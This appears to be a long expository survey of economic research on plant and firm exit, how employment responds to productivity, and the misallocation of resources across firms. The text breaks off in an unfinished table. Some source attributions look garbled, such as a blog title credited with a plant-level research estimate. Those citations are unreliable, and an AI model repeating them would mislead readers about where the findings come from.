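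Timothy Dunne, Mark Roberts and Larry Samuelson provided the standard evidence in *The Growth and Failure of U.S. Manufacturing Plants* (1989). They followed more than 200,000 plants that entered American manufacturing between 1967 and 1977, and compared them by size and age together. Failure rates fell with both size and age. The growth rates of surviving plants did too, as one would expect if young plants are still adjusting towards their proper scale. The separate effect of age favours Jovanovic's model.

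Dunne and his co-authors found that, counting plants that failed, larger plants had lower average growth than small ones if they were their owner's only plant, but higher average growth if they belonged to a firm with several. Neither basic model accounts for this difference, because both treat a firm as a single producer.

Jovanovic's model has trouble explaining why older businesses close. In the model, an owner with twenty years of results has almost nothing left to learn, so closures should nearly stop. But the American establishments that opened in 1994 were still closing at about 4.5 percent a year after fifteen years. Older businesses must still face new events, such as the arrival of a competitor, the loss of a customer or a retirement, which Hopenhayn's model represents as shocks. Most later work combines learning with shocks.

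Bellone, Musso and Quéré (2008), in *Market Selection Along the Firm Life Cycle*, studied French manufacturers in the 1990s and found that firms that closed had low productivity and low profits. Selection was harsher on young firms, which they attribute to industry structures that protect mature ones. Mature firms survived a temporary loss of efficiency but not persistently bad performance. Both models allow for this, because an owner with a long record gives little weight to one bad year, and an owner who expects a recovery waits for it. Neither reason for staying open applies to a mature firm whose costs stay high.

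### Where unproductive plants end up

Low-productivity plants are more likely to close, as *Reallocation in the Great Recession* (Foster, Grim and Haltiwanger, 2016) and many other studies have found. *Productivity Dynamics in Manufacturing Plants* (Baily, Hulten and Campbell, 1992) built transition tables by ranking plants within American manufacturing industries by productivity, dividing them into fifths, and looking up each plant's position in a later census. Plants at the top tended to stay there. Plants at the bottom closed more often, but many survived and moved up the rankings.

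About 20 percent of the plants making concrete, white bread and the other nine products with known prices closed within five years. Physical productivity one standard deviation below average raised a plant's chance of closing by an estimated 1.0 percentage point. If productivity follows a bell curve, the average plant in the bottom fifth is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, so about 21 percent of that fifth should close within five years, compared with 19 percent of the top fifth.

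What happens to the rest depends on whether productivity gaps fade steadily or are mostly permanent. The yearly correlation of 0.79 in those industries is consistent with both.

| 100 plants in the bottom fifth, five years later | Gaps fade steadily | Gaps mostly permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 21 | 21 |
| Still in the bottom fifth | 26 | 50 |
| Moved up | 52 | 29 |

(The first column does not add up to 100 because of rounding.) In either case, nearly four-fifths of the least productive plants are still open. Errors in the records weaken the measured link between productivity and closure, but even if the true effect were three times the measured one, only 24 percent of the bottom fifth would close. Most closures in these industries would happen regardless of physical productivity, so a high exit rate is not a sign that a market is removing its inefficient producers quickly.

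Baily and his co-authors found persistence at the top, which suggests that steady fading is too simple an explanation. But their tables, like other plant records, cannot show why a surviving plant moved up.

### The shadow of death

Firms that close have often been doing badly for a long time. Zvi Griliches and Haim Regev studied Israeli industrial firms from 1979 to 1988 and found that firms that later closed were less productive than the others several years before closing. They called this the shadow of death. Later studies have also used the phrase for a decline in the years before a firm closes.

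Low productivity before a closure has different implications depending on whether it is long-standing or recent. Suppose two bakeries close this year. One has been 0.15 log points below its industry's average productivity for eight years, while the other was average until two years ago and then fell by the same amount. The first survived for eight years despite its low productivity, so competition was slow to remove it. In the second, the coming closure may have caused the decline. An owner who plans to retire stops replacing ovens, and good bakers leave when they sense the shop has no future. Sales can also drop before the owner cuts staff, which lowers output per worker even if the bakery's methods are as good as ever.

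Measuring productivity only in the last year before closure therefore overstates how much low productivity causes closure. Measuring it five years earlier avoids most of that problem, but misses firms that closed because their costs rose during those five years. The best way to estimate the effect of lasting low productivity would be to study firms whose productivity had been low and stable for years, and the French results for mature firms come closest to that.

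### How long listed companies last

Exits look different among publicly traded companies, which are larger and older than the typical business. In *The Mortality of Companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp, Marcus Hamilton, Geoffrey West and Luís Bettencourt examined more than 25,000 such companies in North America between 1950 and 2009. They found a half-life of about ten years, regardless of industry, which corresponds to an exit rate of 6.7 percent a year. Age made almost no difference. A company listed for thirty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five.

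A half-life of ten years is weak evidence of fierce competition, because Daepp and her co-authors count a company as dead when it stops reporting sales under its own name. The most common recorded reason is a merger or acquisition, far ahead of bankruptcy or liquidation. The factories, staff and customers of an acquired company usually pass to the buyer. Some of these companies were failing and sold cheaply, while others were so successful that a larger firm paid a high price for them.

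An acquisition can still end a costly practice, since the buyer may impose its own way of working on the day it takes over. The acquired business has then abandoned the practice, even though a list of companies would record an exit. An acquisition can also spread a costly practice, if the buyer has one and extends it to the business it has bought.

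## How fast less productive firms shrink, and why the response has weakened

A plant can stay open while shedding workers every year. In *Reallocation in the Great Recession*, Foster and colleagues measured closure and shrinkage together. They used about 2.2 million yearly records of American manufacturing plants from 1981 to 2010 to relate each plant's productivity in one year to what happened to it over the next. They focused on recessions but also estimated the relationship in normal times, defined as years when unemployment in the plant's state did not change.

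### One year's productivity and the next year's growth

Without the terms for recessions, their regression is

$$Y_{i,t+1} = \beta\,\text{TFP}_{it} + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_{i,t+1}$$

$Y$ is either the plant's employment growth or whether it closed. TFP is the log of the plant's revenue productivity relative to its industry's average that year. The controls include the plant's employment and state, the size of the firm that owns it, and the year. Employment growth comes from payroll records and productivity from separate census forms, so errors in one don't carry over to the other.

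Foster and colleagues divide the change in a plant's employment $E$ by the average of its old and new levels:

$$g = \frac{E_{t+1} - E_t}{\tfrac{1}{2}(E_{t+1} + E_t)}$$

The growth rate is the change in jobs divided by the average of the starting and ending numbers. A plant that goes from 100 workers to 90 has a growth rate of −10/95, or −0.105. One that goes from 100 to zero has a rate of −100/50, or −2, so the measure counts a closure as twice the actual job loss. The averages in the paper confirm that closures are included this way. About 8 percent of plants closed each year and the survivors shrank by about 1 percent, which gives 0.08 × (−2) + 0.92 × (−0.01) = −0.169, in line with the published average of −0.17.

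The table gives the estimated effect of one log point of extra productivity. Young firms are those less than five years old.

| Outcome over the next year | All plants | Plants of mature firms | Plants of young firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, counting closures as −2 | 0.157 | 0.138 | 0.237 |
| Chance of closing | −0.060 | −0.054 | −0.085 |
| Growth of plants that stay open | 0.041 | 0.034 | 0.075 |

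About three-quarters of the 0.157 comes from closures (2 × 0.060 = 0.120). The effect on a plant's expected number of jobs is smaller, about 0.10 per log point, because the 0.157 counts a closure as a 200% loss, although a plant can lose only 100% of its jobs.

The standard deviation of productivity was 0.36 log points. Together, the estimates and the averages show what a typical plant could expect at different productivity levels.

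| | One standard deviation below average | Average | One standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity relative to average | 30% lower | – | 43% higher |
| Chance of closing within a year | 10.2% | 8.0% | 5.8% |
| Growth if it stays open | −2.5% | −1.0% | +0.5% |
| Expected share of its jobs left after a year | 88% | 91% | 95% |

The plants in the outer columns differ by about 11 percentage points in the paper's growth measure, 4 points in the chance of closing and 3 points in the growth of surviving plants. The more productive plant gets twice as much output from the same inputs, but it keeps only about 7 percent more of its original jobs over a year. For plants of young firms, the gap in the growth measure is about 17 points.

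These yearly effects look large compared with the earlier results for concrete, white bread and the other products with known prices. In those industries, a plant with revenue productivity one log point higher was 6.3 percentage points less likely to close over five years. Foster and colleagues find almost the same effect, 6.0 points, in a single year. Part of the difference arises because productivity gaps shrink over time. If they shrink by 20 to 40 percent a year, a first-year effect of 6 points adds up to about 14 to 20 points over five years, rather than 30. The total is somewhat lower still because plants that have already closed drop out. The rest of the difference may come from differences between the industries, or from the shadow of death, which affects a yearly regression most.

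Foster and colleagues also estimated how much these responses raise an industry's average productivity. They held each plant's productivity fixed, let employment shift as the regression predicts, and found a gain of 2.1 log points in a normal year. That is probably too high, since they put the total growth of a similar average in earlier studies at about 1 log point a year. If they applied the predicted growth rates directly, they counted closures double here too, and correcting for that lowers the gain to about 1.4 points. Productive plants also tend to fall back towards the average the following year, which would remove another 20 to 40 percent of the gain.

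### Why other studies call selection weak

Several studies discussed earlier found little sign of strong selection, including those by Bottazzi, Dosi and their co-authors on sales growth in Italy and France, and by Dosi, Moschella and their co-authors on four large economies.

The American plant records support this view more than the clear averages suggest. Plants' growth rates had a standard deviation of 0.65, so the share of the variation in growth that productivity explains is roughly

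$$\left(\frac{0.157 \times 0.36}{0.65}\right)^2 \approx 0.008$$

That is less than 1 percent, and among plants that stayed open it is less than 0.2 percent. Nearly all the difference between one plant's year and another's comes from other things, such as a lost contract, a new customer, a change of owner or a mistake in the records.

Productivity can have a clear average effect on closures yet explain little of the variation in which plants close. Among 1,000 plants one standard deviation below their industry's average productivity, about 102 will close within a year, compared with about 58 among 1,000 plants one standard deviation above it. Using productivity to pick out the plants that will close would mostly fail, because about nine-tenths of the less productive plants survive and many of the more productive ones close. But the less productive group will reliably lose more plants. With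 2.2 million observations, Foster and colleagues could estimate that average difference precisely, regardless of how much of the variation it explains.

The Italian and French study also measured the response by sales growth, which would miss most of the American effect. Sales growth can be calculated only for firms open in both years, and three-quarters of the overall response in the American data came from closures.

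Productivity's explanatory power also depends on the length of the period. If a lasting disadvantage slows a firm's growth by the same amount every year, its effect is ten times as large after ten years as after one. Good and bad luck partly cancel out, so their combined effect grows only about threefold. Productivity would then explain roughly ten times as much of the variation in growth over a decade as over a year, though starting from a very low level. Low explanatory power in yearly data is therefore a good reason to doubt forecasts about a single firm, but a weaker reason to doubt that a shared handicap would slowly reduce a large group's market share.

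### The decline in job reallocation

The rate at which American businesses add and cut jobs has been falling for decades. Economists measure it with the job reallocation rate, which is the jobs created by new and growing establishments plus the jobs lost at shrinking and closing ones, as a percentage of employment. In *Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level*, Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis (2024) report that this rate averaged 33.3 percent a year in the 1980s and 27.3 percent from 2000 to 2019. It averaged 29.7 percent from 2001 to 2010, which implies an average of about 25 percent for the 2010s.

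A lower rate of job reallocation can be a good sign. In an early version of their research, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) attribute most of the decline before 2000 to retail, where national chains were replacing single-store firms. The chains' stores were about 30 log points more productive than single-store firms, and they opened and closed much less often. Once a chain has taken over a local market, fewer jobs move between stores even though the market has become more efficient.

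That explanation does not cover the years after 2000, when reallocation fell in every sector, including high-tech industries, where it had risen during the 1980s and 1990s. Young firms add and cut jobs faster than old ones, but Decker and colleagues found that the shift toward older firms accounted for only about a quarter of the decline. Most of it took place among firms of the same age.

### Smaller shocks or a weaker response

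Businesses grow or shrink in response to shocks, meaning changes in efficiency or demand. Reallocation could have slowed because shocks became smaller or because businesses responded less to shocks of the same size. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that shocks had become larger but businesses had become less responsive.

Costlier hiring widens the gaps in sales per worker between firms, while smaller shocks would narrow them. Suppose Northside buys a better oven, so that each baker brings in more money. If hiring is cheap, the bakery takes on bakers until another one would add no more revenue than his wage, and sales per baker fall back towards the usual level. If hiring is expensive, it stops sooner and sales per baker stay high. In the American data, the gaps in both sales per worker and TFP widened.

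The timing in high-tech manufacturing also points to a weaker response. Reallocation and responsiveness there rose until about 2000 and then fell, while the spread of productivity was flat or rose gradually throughout. According to Naked Capitalism's *Leaving Money on the Table* (2018), employment at young high-tech plants with productivity one standard deviation above their industry's average grew about 16 percentage points faster in the 1990s than at average ones. Decker and colleagues (2018) estimate that the response of such plants after 2000 was only about half its 1990s peak. For young high-tech firms across the whole economy, it was about two-thirds of the peak.

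A simple model in Decker and colleagues' online appendix shows what a complete response would look like. Without any cost of hiring or dismissal, a firm's employment growth is

$$\Delta e_t = \frac{a_t}{1-\phi} - e_{t-1}$$

Here $e$ is the log of employment and $a$ the log of efficiency and demand combined, both relative to the industry. The parameter $\phi$ measures how well revenue holds up as the firm expands, and Decker and colleagues set it at 0.67. At that value, a firm whose physical efficiency falls by 5 percent would immediately cut its workforce by about 10 percent and then stop shrinking, because its size would fit its new efficiency.

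The regressions compare plants of the same size, so they capture part of this adjustment. A plant with a lasting handicap would face a higher risk of closing every year for as long as the handicap made it less profitable, but if it survived, it would not necessarily keep shrinking by the same percentage for decades.

Actual responses are far smaller than the model's. In the model, with $\phi$ at 0.67, a change of one log point in $a$ changes employment by about 3 log points within a year. The appendix estimates, shown in the table, are 0.2 to 0.4. The table's last column assumes that each trend starts from zero in the first year of the data.

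| Sample | Firms | Response in first year | Change per year | Implied response in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing plants, from 1981 | Young | 0.44 | −0.0042 | 0.30 |
| Manufacturing plants, from 1981 | Mature | 0.31 | −0.0020 | 0.25 |
| Firms in nearly all private industries, from 1996 | Young | 0.32 | −0.0033 | 0.26 |
| Firms in nearly all private industries, from 1996 | Mature | 0.26 | −0.0032 | 0.20 |

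On that assumption, the response fell by about 30 percent at young firms' manufacturing plants and by about 20 percent in the other groups. The manufacturing rows use a measure of TFP that includes demand as well as efficiency, and the others use sales per worker, so the levels aren't comparable with each other or with the 0.157 that Foster and colleagues found.

Cooper and colleagues also studied manufacturing plants, comparing the 1980s directly with the 2000s. They looked at the part of a plant's profitability that its profitability the year before would not have predicted, rather than at its level of productivity.

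| | 1980s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| Plants closing each year | 10.0% | 8.3% |
| Share of workers at plants whose employment changed by less than 2.5 percent | 19.7% | 24.3% |
| Growth of surviving plants per log point of surprise | 0.113 | 0.064 |
| Chance of closing per log point of profitability | −0.081 | −0.059 |

Productivity's effect on surviving plants' growth fell by more than two-fifths, and its effect on closure fell by more than a quarter. Plants also cut more jobs after an unexpected fall in productivity than they added after an equal rise. In the 1980s, an unexpected fall of half a log point lowered a plant's growth by about 7 percentage points, while an equal rise added about 4. By the 2000s, these effects had shrunk to about 4 and 2 points. The 0.157 figure is an average for 1981 to 2010, so it probably overstates how strongly plants responded at the end of that period.

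### What made businesses respond less

Cooper and colleagues attribute most of the decline to higher costs of changing a plant's workforce. They built a model in which plants choose how many people to employ, and adjusted its parameters to match the behavior of real plants in each decade. When they kept the cost of adjusting employment at its 1980s level and set everything else to the 2000s estimates, the model no longer fitted the later data. A greater preference for immediate profit could not reproduce the whole decline by itself.

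This result does not show which cost of hiring or firing rose, because recruitment, training, severance pay and the risk of a lawsuit would all appear in the model as the same cost. A government would deal with each of them differently. Decker and colleagues use another model to show that the response can also weaken if more productive firms face a heavier implicit tax, even when hiring and firing cost nothing.

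The main rival explanation is market power. A firm with little competition can respond to lower costs by keeping more profit on each sale instead of cutting its price and expanding. Economists including Jan De Loecker and Jan Eeckhout have reported a large rise in American markups, the ratio of price to cost, and have linked it to weaker responsiveness. Cooper and colleagues reply that part of this rise may not be real. Researchers often infer markups from the ratio of a firm's sales to its spending on labour or other inputs, assuming that firms can change those inputs freely. If hiring is costly, successful firms have too few workers for their sales and appear to have high markups. In their simulations, higher costs of adjusting inputs produce about half of the measured increase.

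The adjustment-cost explanation has less support in Europe. Firms there have also become less responsive to shocks, but the shocks have become smaller. Among German firms, changes in markups and in the role of labour in production explain the weaker response better than adjustment costs do. The explanation for the United States may therefore not apply elsewhere, even though the trend is similar.

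The response could appear weaker only because the data got worse. Random errors in measured productivity widen the apparent gaps between plants and make growth look less closely related to productivity, so larger errors could produce both main findings. If errors grew from 25 to 40 percent of the variance in measured productivity, the estimated response would fall by a fifth even if plants behaved the same way. Decker and colleagues simulated errors in employment and found little effect, but the errors they chose were small, with a standard deviation of 3.3 percent. Their stronger evidence against this explanation is that responsiveness also declined when they measured it with administrative records of sales and employment, which do not depend on the manufacturing survey.

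Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* raised a different objection, that the financial crisis of 2008 and 2009 might explain the difference between the periods before and after 2000, since the earlier years contain nothing like it. Decker and colleagues point out that reallocation was already falling in every sector before the crisis. They also controlled for the year and for changes in each state's unemployment, and let the effect of productivity vary with unemployment. These controls would not remove an effect of the credit collapse that was unrelated to local unemployment, but they make it unlikely that the recession caused the whole decline, especially in high-tech manufacturing, where the response began to weaken years earlier.

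If productive firms expand less, the economy loses output. Decker and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the weaker response had left private-sector productivity about 5 percentage points lower in 2013 than it would otherwise have been. Cooper and colleagues put the loss for manufacturing in the 2000s at about 8 points. Both figures come from simulating what would have happened if the response had not weakened, so they are less certain than the weakening itself.

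### New businesses since 2020

*Surging Business Formation in the Pandemic* (Decker and Haltiwanger, 2023) examines the sharp rise in new American businesses during the pandemic. A lasting increase would raise job reallocation, because young firms close more often and those that survive grow faster. It would have a smaller effect on responsiveness. In the figures from Foster and colleagues, about 20 percent of manufacturing plants belonged to young firms. If that share rose to 30 percent and young and older firms each responded as before, the average response would rise from 0.158 to 0.168, or by about 6 percent. The estimated declines within age groups are at least three times as large as that increase.

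Most new establishments are also very small, so a large rise in their number moves few jobs at first. The surge could have a larger effect if some of them grow into serious competitors, which takes years, or if established firms respond faster because they fear losing business to them.

The decline would reverse only if firms of a given age responded more strongly to their own productivity. The estimates cannot show whether that has happened, because Decker and colleagues' productivity data end in 2013 and Cooper and colleagues' end in 2010. Counts of new businesses for 2025 and 2026 would not show it either, because they don't measure whether the more productive firms are the ones that grow.

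## Frictions that keep resources in less productive firms

Hiring and firing costs, which Cooper and colleagues blame for American plants' weaker response, make it harder to move resources between firms. Size limits, licences and unequal access to credit can also keep workers and machines in less productive firms. Economists measure the combined effect by estimating how much more an industry could produce if the same inputs were divided differently among its firms.

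Suppose one more baker would add $300 a day to sales at Northside but only $200 at Southside. Moving a baker from Southside to Northside raises their combined sales by $100 a day. Each further move raises sales by less, because an extra baker adds less at Northside as its staff grows and more at Southside as its staff shrinks. The gains end when an extra baker would add the same amount at both. Until then, the industry has misallocation, meaning that another feasible division of its inputs would yield more output.

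Firms can differ in physical productivity without resources being misallocated. Northside may get 25 percent more bread than Southside from the same inputs and already be the right size, because it has expanded until another baker would add only $200 there, the same as at Southside. Resources are misallocated when something stops Northside from growing that far or keeps Southside too large.

### From hidden taxes to lost output

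Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, treat every such obstacle as a tax or subsidy on a particular firm. Firm $i$'s profit is

$$\pi_i = (1-\tau_i)P_iY_i - wL_i - (1+\kappa_i)RK_i$$

where $P_iY_i$ is its sales, $w$ the wage, $L_i$ its labour, $R$ the normal cost of capital and $K_i$ its capital. The hidden tax on sales, $\tau_i$, is positive for a firm that officials prevent from expanding and negative for one that they subsidize. The hidden tax on capital, $\kappa_i$, is high for a firm that no bank will lend to.

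In the model each firm sells its own variety of the industry's product, and all of them charge the same markup over cost. Without hidden taxes, a firm that is twice as productive charges half the price, so every firm earns the same revenue from a given bundle of inputs. Revenue productivity then differs only where the taxes do:

$$\text{TFPR}_i \propto \frac{(1+\kappa_i)^{\alpha}}{1-\tau_i}$$

A firm that loses 20 percent of its sales to a hidden tax must earn 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much revenue per unit of input as an untaxed rival to keep the same amount after the tax. High revenue productivity (TFPR) is therefore a sign that a firm is too small, and low TFPR is a sign that it is too large.

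If the logs of physical and revenue productivity follow bell curves, the industry's productivity is

$$\log \text{TFP} = \log \text{TFP}^* - \frac{\sigma}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}(\log \text{TFPR})$$

Here $\text{TFP}^*$ is the productivity the industry would achieve without hidden taxes, and $\sigma$ measures how easily buyers switch between varieties. The loss depends on the square of the gaps, so doubling every gap quadruples the loss.

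Hsieh and Klenow set $\sigma$ at 3, the low end of published estimates, and applied the model to manufacturing records from three countries. They calculated the gains from actual plant data. The table compares their results with the formula's.

| | Standard deviation of log revenue productivity | Gain from removing all gaps, by the formula | Gain from removing all gaps, Hsieh and Klenow | Gain from reaching the American level of 1997 |
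|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1997 | 0.49 | 43% | 43% | – |
| China, 2005 | 0.63 | 81% | 87% | 30% |
| India, 1994 | 0.67 | 96% | 128% | 59% |

They put more weight on the last column because errors in the records and flaws in the model create apparent gaps even in the United States. Across all the years they studied, allocating resources as efficiently as the United States did would have raised manufacturing productivity by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. On these figures, misallocation explains about half of China's productivity gap with the United States and a third of India's.

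In the model's efficient allocation, 45 percent of Indian plants and 33 percent of Chinese firms would shrink by at least half, compared with 18 percent of American plants.

### When productive firms pay the penalty

The damage depends on which firms face the obstacles. Restuccia and Rogerson (2008), in *Policy distortions and aggregate productivity with heterogeneous establishments*, built a model economy that matches the size distribution of American establishments. In the model, they taxed the sales of half the establishments and subsidized the other half, setting the subsidy to keep total capital unchanged. Labour supply was also fixed, so any fall in output had to come from how capital and labour were divided among establishments.

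| Tax on half of establishments | Fall in TFP if the tax is random | Fall in TFP if the more productive half pays |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 10% |
| 20% | 4% | 20% |
| 30% | 7% | 27% |
| 40% | 8% | 31% |

A tax that falls on establishments at random makes equally productive ones differ in size. This wastes some output, because each establishment has diminishing returns, but it does not favour less productive establishments over more productive ones. A tax on only the more productive half moves inputs to the less productive half. Without taxes, the less productive half makes less than 8 percent of the model economy's output. A 40 percent tax on the more productive half, with a matching subsidy for the less productive half, raises that share to 92 percent by making it profitable for unproductive establishments to expand.

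The model describes an economy that has fully adjusted. In it, a 1 percent rise in the price that an establishment keeps after tax raises its capital by 6.7 percent, far more than real firms adjust in a year. A real economy would take much longer than a year to lose this much output, or to recover it after a reform.

Real obstacles seem to hinder productive firms most. Hsieh and Klenow found correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between physical productivity and the hidden taxes on labour and capital in China and India, and Klenow (2022) lists this correlation among five basic facts about misallocation. Part of it may be spurious, because the researchers calculate both from the same sales figures. A firm that overstates its sales looks both more productive and more heavily taxed.

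### Size limits and licences

India long reserved many products for small firms. These products made up 21 percent of value added in the average industry. Hsieh and Klenow found that the variance of log revenue productivity was 0.37 higher in an industry with every product reserved than in one with none. If the restrictions caused that difference, the formula implies that they lowered productivity in the average industry by about 11 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and the government may have reserved products in industries that were already unusual.

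Licensing also kept efficient plants from freely adding capacity until the government removed the requirement, in 1985 for some industries and in 1991 for others. In the industries freed in 1991, plants with fast-growing physical productivity (the 90th percentile of growth) had revenue productivity 1.2 log points higher before the reform than plants with slow-growing productivity (the 10th percentile). After the reform, the gap was 0.6 log points, as one would expect if improving plants could now expand and cut their prices.

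However, the reform did not reduce the overall spread of revenue productivity in those industries. The spread rose where size limits applied and fell slightly where they didn't, though the fall could be due to chance. At the average share of reserved products, the two effects cancel out. Removing one restriction may achieve little while another still constrains firms.

### Labour rules, hiring and firing

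In a number of countries, rules on hiring and dismissal apply only to firms above a certain size (Bartelsman, Haltiwanger and Scarpetta, 2013, *Cross-Country Differences in Productivity*). Suppose such rules cost a bakery $200 a day once it employs 50 people, and each extra baker brings in $20 a day more than his wage. A bakery with 49 employees would have to hire at least ten more bakers to cover that cost. Unless it has enough customers for that, it stays at 49, and the bakers it would have hired work somewhere less productive.

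Labour rules can also protect small producers by raising only their larger rivals' costs. Hsieh and Klenow cite a McKinsey study of Brazilian retailing, in which regulation made labour more expensive for supermarkets than for informal shops. The informal shops kept a large share of the market despite their low productivity.

Hsieh and Klenow looked for a similar effect in Indian manufacturing, using an index of each state's labour regulation, and found no significant relationship between regulation and the spread of revenue productivity. The test was weak because they had to average the state scores for each industry, which hides differences in regulation between plants in the same industry.

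Firing costs keep workers where they are even if every firm faces the same rules. If dismissing a baker costs $2,000 and the owner loses $10 each day she keeps him, dismissal takes 200 working days to pay for itself. An owner who expects business to recover before then keeps him. She is also slower to hire in good times, because she may have to pay the $2,000 later.

Restuccia and Rogerson's model gives some idea of how much labour costs can matter, although it tests wage differences, not firing costs. TFP fell by 11 percent when a random half of establishments paid 50 percent more for labour and the other half paid 50 percent less, and by 33 percent when the more productive half paid more. These wage differences are much larger than most labour rules would create.

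### Finance

Two identical firms might borrow at different rates, one from a state bank at 5 percent and the other from a moneylender at 20 percent. Each would invest until another dollar of capital earned just enough to cover its interest. Moving a dollar from the first firm to the second would therefore raise output by 15 cents a year.

Capital seems to be more badly allocated than labour. In Hsieh and Klenow's Chinese data for 2005, removing only the hidden taxes on capital would raise productivity by 60 percent, compared with 24 percent for removing only those on labour. The Indian figures for 1994 are 78 and 33 percent. Credit is one possible reason. Another is that capital is poorly measured in firms' accounts, although adjusting the book values for inflation hardly changed the gains relative to the United States.

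Revenue productivity was 0.415 log points lower at Chinese state-owned firms than at private domestic ones, which suggests that cheap credit or other support kept the state-owned firms too large. The state-owned share of firms fell from 29 percent in 1998 to 8 percent in 2005, and the surviving state firms partly caught up. Hsieh and Klenow attribute 39 percent of China's improvement in allocation over those years to the shrinking gap between state-owned and other firms.

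Cheap credit can also let a firm keep a costly practice. A bakery that spends a third of its budget on capital can roughly offset a 5 percent cost disadvantage if it pays 15 percent less for capital than its rivals do.

Limited access to credit can't explain every difference in the return on capital. Klenow reports that much of the variation in value added per unit of capital in American manufacturing is between plants of the same firm. A firm can move its own money between plants without borrowing, so something other than credit must cause that variation.

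### Slow adjustment of capital

John Asker, Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker argued in 2014 that revenue productivity can differ between firms because capital takes time and money to adjust. Suppose a bakery finds a better way to bake but needs a year to install another oven. Until then it has high revenue productivity and looks like a firm that someone is holding back. If every firm has good and bad surprises each year, some will always have too much capital and others too little, even if they all invest sensibly. A government could not raise output by reallocating capital unless it could install ovens more cheaply than the firms can.

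Productivity gaps are wider in China and India than in the United States, and Hsieh and Klenow conclude that Chinese and Indian plants faced greater barriers to adjustment, not greater shocks. Yearly surprises in profitability had almost the same standard deviation in all three countries, at 0.56 log points in the United States, 0.59 in China and 0.57 in India. Yet the spread of revenue productivity was about 50% larger in China and India than in the United States. Chinese and Indian plants also changed their inputs less. The standard deviation of input growth was 0.45 in China and 0.28 in India, compared with 0.68 in the United States. The barriers need not be policies. For example, equipment may take longer to arrive.

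### What else could produce the gaps

The Hsieh–Klenow method uses revenue productivity to estimate hidden taxes, or "distortions", on firms. Haltiwanger, Kulick and Syverson (2018) show in *Misallocation Measures* that this step is valid only under one strict set of assumptions about demand and technology. If demand or technology differs from those assumptions, the estimated distortions may not be signs of inefficiency.

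The earlier bakery model of cost and demand shows how this can happen. In it, a producer passes only half of any cost saving on to its customers. If Northside's loaves cost $2.00 to make and Southside's $2.50, and $A$, which reflects how tough competition is, is $3.00, Northside charges $2.50 and Southside $2.75. Northside then earns $1.25 in revenue for each dollar of inputs, and Southside $1.10. Hsieh and Klenow's method would attribute the difference to a 12 percent hidden tax on Northside, but nobody is taxing it. Northside is still smaller than it should be because its markup is higher, but a government could not fix this by reforming banks or labour law.

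Hsieh and Klenow anticipated part of this objection. If large firms everywhere charged higher markups, revenue productivity would rise with size in every country. It rises strongly in India and mostly rises in China, but if anything falls slightly in the United States. Markups alone are therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the countries.

Haltiwanger and colleagues allowed for more general forms of demand and supply and found that much of the variation in revenue productivity reflects shifts in demand, either directly or through distortions correlated with demand. They also showed that under general conditions the variance of revenue productivity is not enough to determine how much output is lost to misallocation, so the formula with $\sigma/2$ no longer gives the loss.

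Even within the model, the results depend heavily on $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is 5 instead of 3, the gain from removing all gaps rises from 87 to 184 percent in China and from 128 to 230 percent in India.

Measurement error is a separate objection. Bils, Klenow and Ruane, in *Misallocation or Mismeasurement*, developed a way to detect some of it by comparing changes in revenue with changes in inputs. Suppose a bakery sells $1,200 of bread a day from $1,000 of inputs but always reports $200 too much, so its revenue productivity appears to be 1.4 instead of 1.2. If its inputs and true sales both grow by 10 percent, its reported sales rise by $120, or only 8.6 percent, and the difference from input growth reveals the error. The method would miss the error if the bakery instead overstated its sales by the same percentage every day, because reported sales would then also grow by 10 percent.

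With the correction, Bils and colleagues' estimate of the potential gain from removing all gaps fell from about 123 to 49 percent in the United States, but only from about 111 to 89 percent in India. Before the correction, India appeared to allocate its resources slightly better than the United States. The corrected figures imply that reaching American efficiency would raise Indian productivity by about 27 percent, well below Hsieh and Klenow's estimate of 40 to 60 percent, although the two studies cover different years.

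The correction also removed an apparent severe decline in American allocative efficiency. *Returns to Scale, Productivity Measurement, and Trends in U.S. Manufacturing Misallocation* likewise finds a different trend from the Hsieh–Klenow model, by allowing returns to scale to change over time. The apparent decline is therefore poor evidence that market selection has weakened. Decker and Cooper and their colleagues provide better evidence by directly measuring a fall in the response of employment to productivity.

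### How much selection differs between countries

Bartelsman and colleagues prefer a different measure, the covariance between firms' productivity and size from the Olley–Pakes formula. It measures how much higher an industry's productivity is than it would be if its workers were spread across firms at random. They calculated it for output per worker in manufacturing in eight countries, using the same method and industry weights for all of them.

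| | Standard deviation of log revenue productivity | Covariance of size and output per worker, 1993–2001 | Change in covariance from 1992–96 to 1997–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.39 | 0.51 | +0.09 |
| Netherlands | 0.15 | 0.30 | +0.11 |
| Germany | – | 0.28 | +0.14 |
| France | 0.23 | 0.24 | – |
| Hungary | 0.92 | 0.16 | +0.18 |
| United Kingdom | 0.42 | 0.15 | +0.06 |
| Slovenia | 0.22 | 0.04 | +0.16 |
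| Romania | 0.55 | −0.03 | +0.25 |

The two measures can give very different results. The spread of revenue productivity implies that Slovenia allocated its resources better than the United States, but the covariance implies that Slovenian workers were hardly more likely to be in productive firms than if they had been assigned at random. The covariance seems more believable for a country that had just left central planning.

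The covariance between firm size and labor productivity reflects more than how well resources are allocated. Bartelsman and colleagues assume that every firm needs some staff whatever its output, such as a cashier in a bakery. A larger firm spreads those staff over more output, so output per worker rises with size even without any friction. Some of the 0.51 covariance in the United States is therefore unrelated to competition.

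Romania's covariance between firm size and productivity rose by 0.25 in about five years, as the country moved to a market economy. Since it averaged −0.03 over the whole period, it probably went from about −0.15 to about 0.10. More productive firms therefore tended to be smaller than the rest at first and somewhat larger later. Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes also found a substantial increase in the covariance among American telephone equipment makers after deregulation in the early 1980s. The link between size and productivity can therefore strengthen within a few years when the rules change. Some of the change may have come from large, inefficient firms cutting staff, which also raises the covariance.

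Weak firms do not necessarily survive more easily where resources are poorly allocated. Hsieh and Klenow estimated how many percentage points one log point of lower productivity added to a plant's chance of exit.

| | China | India | United States |
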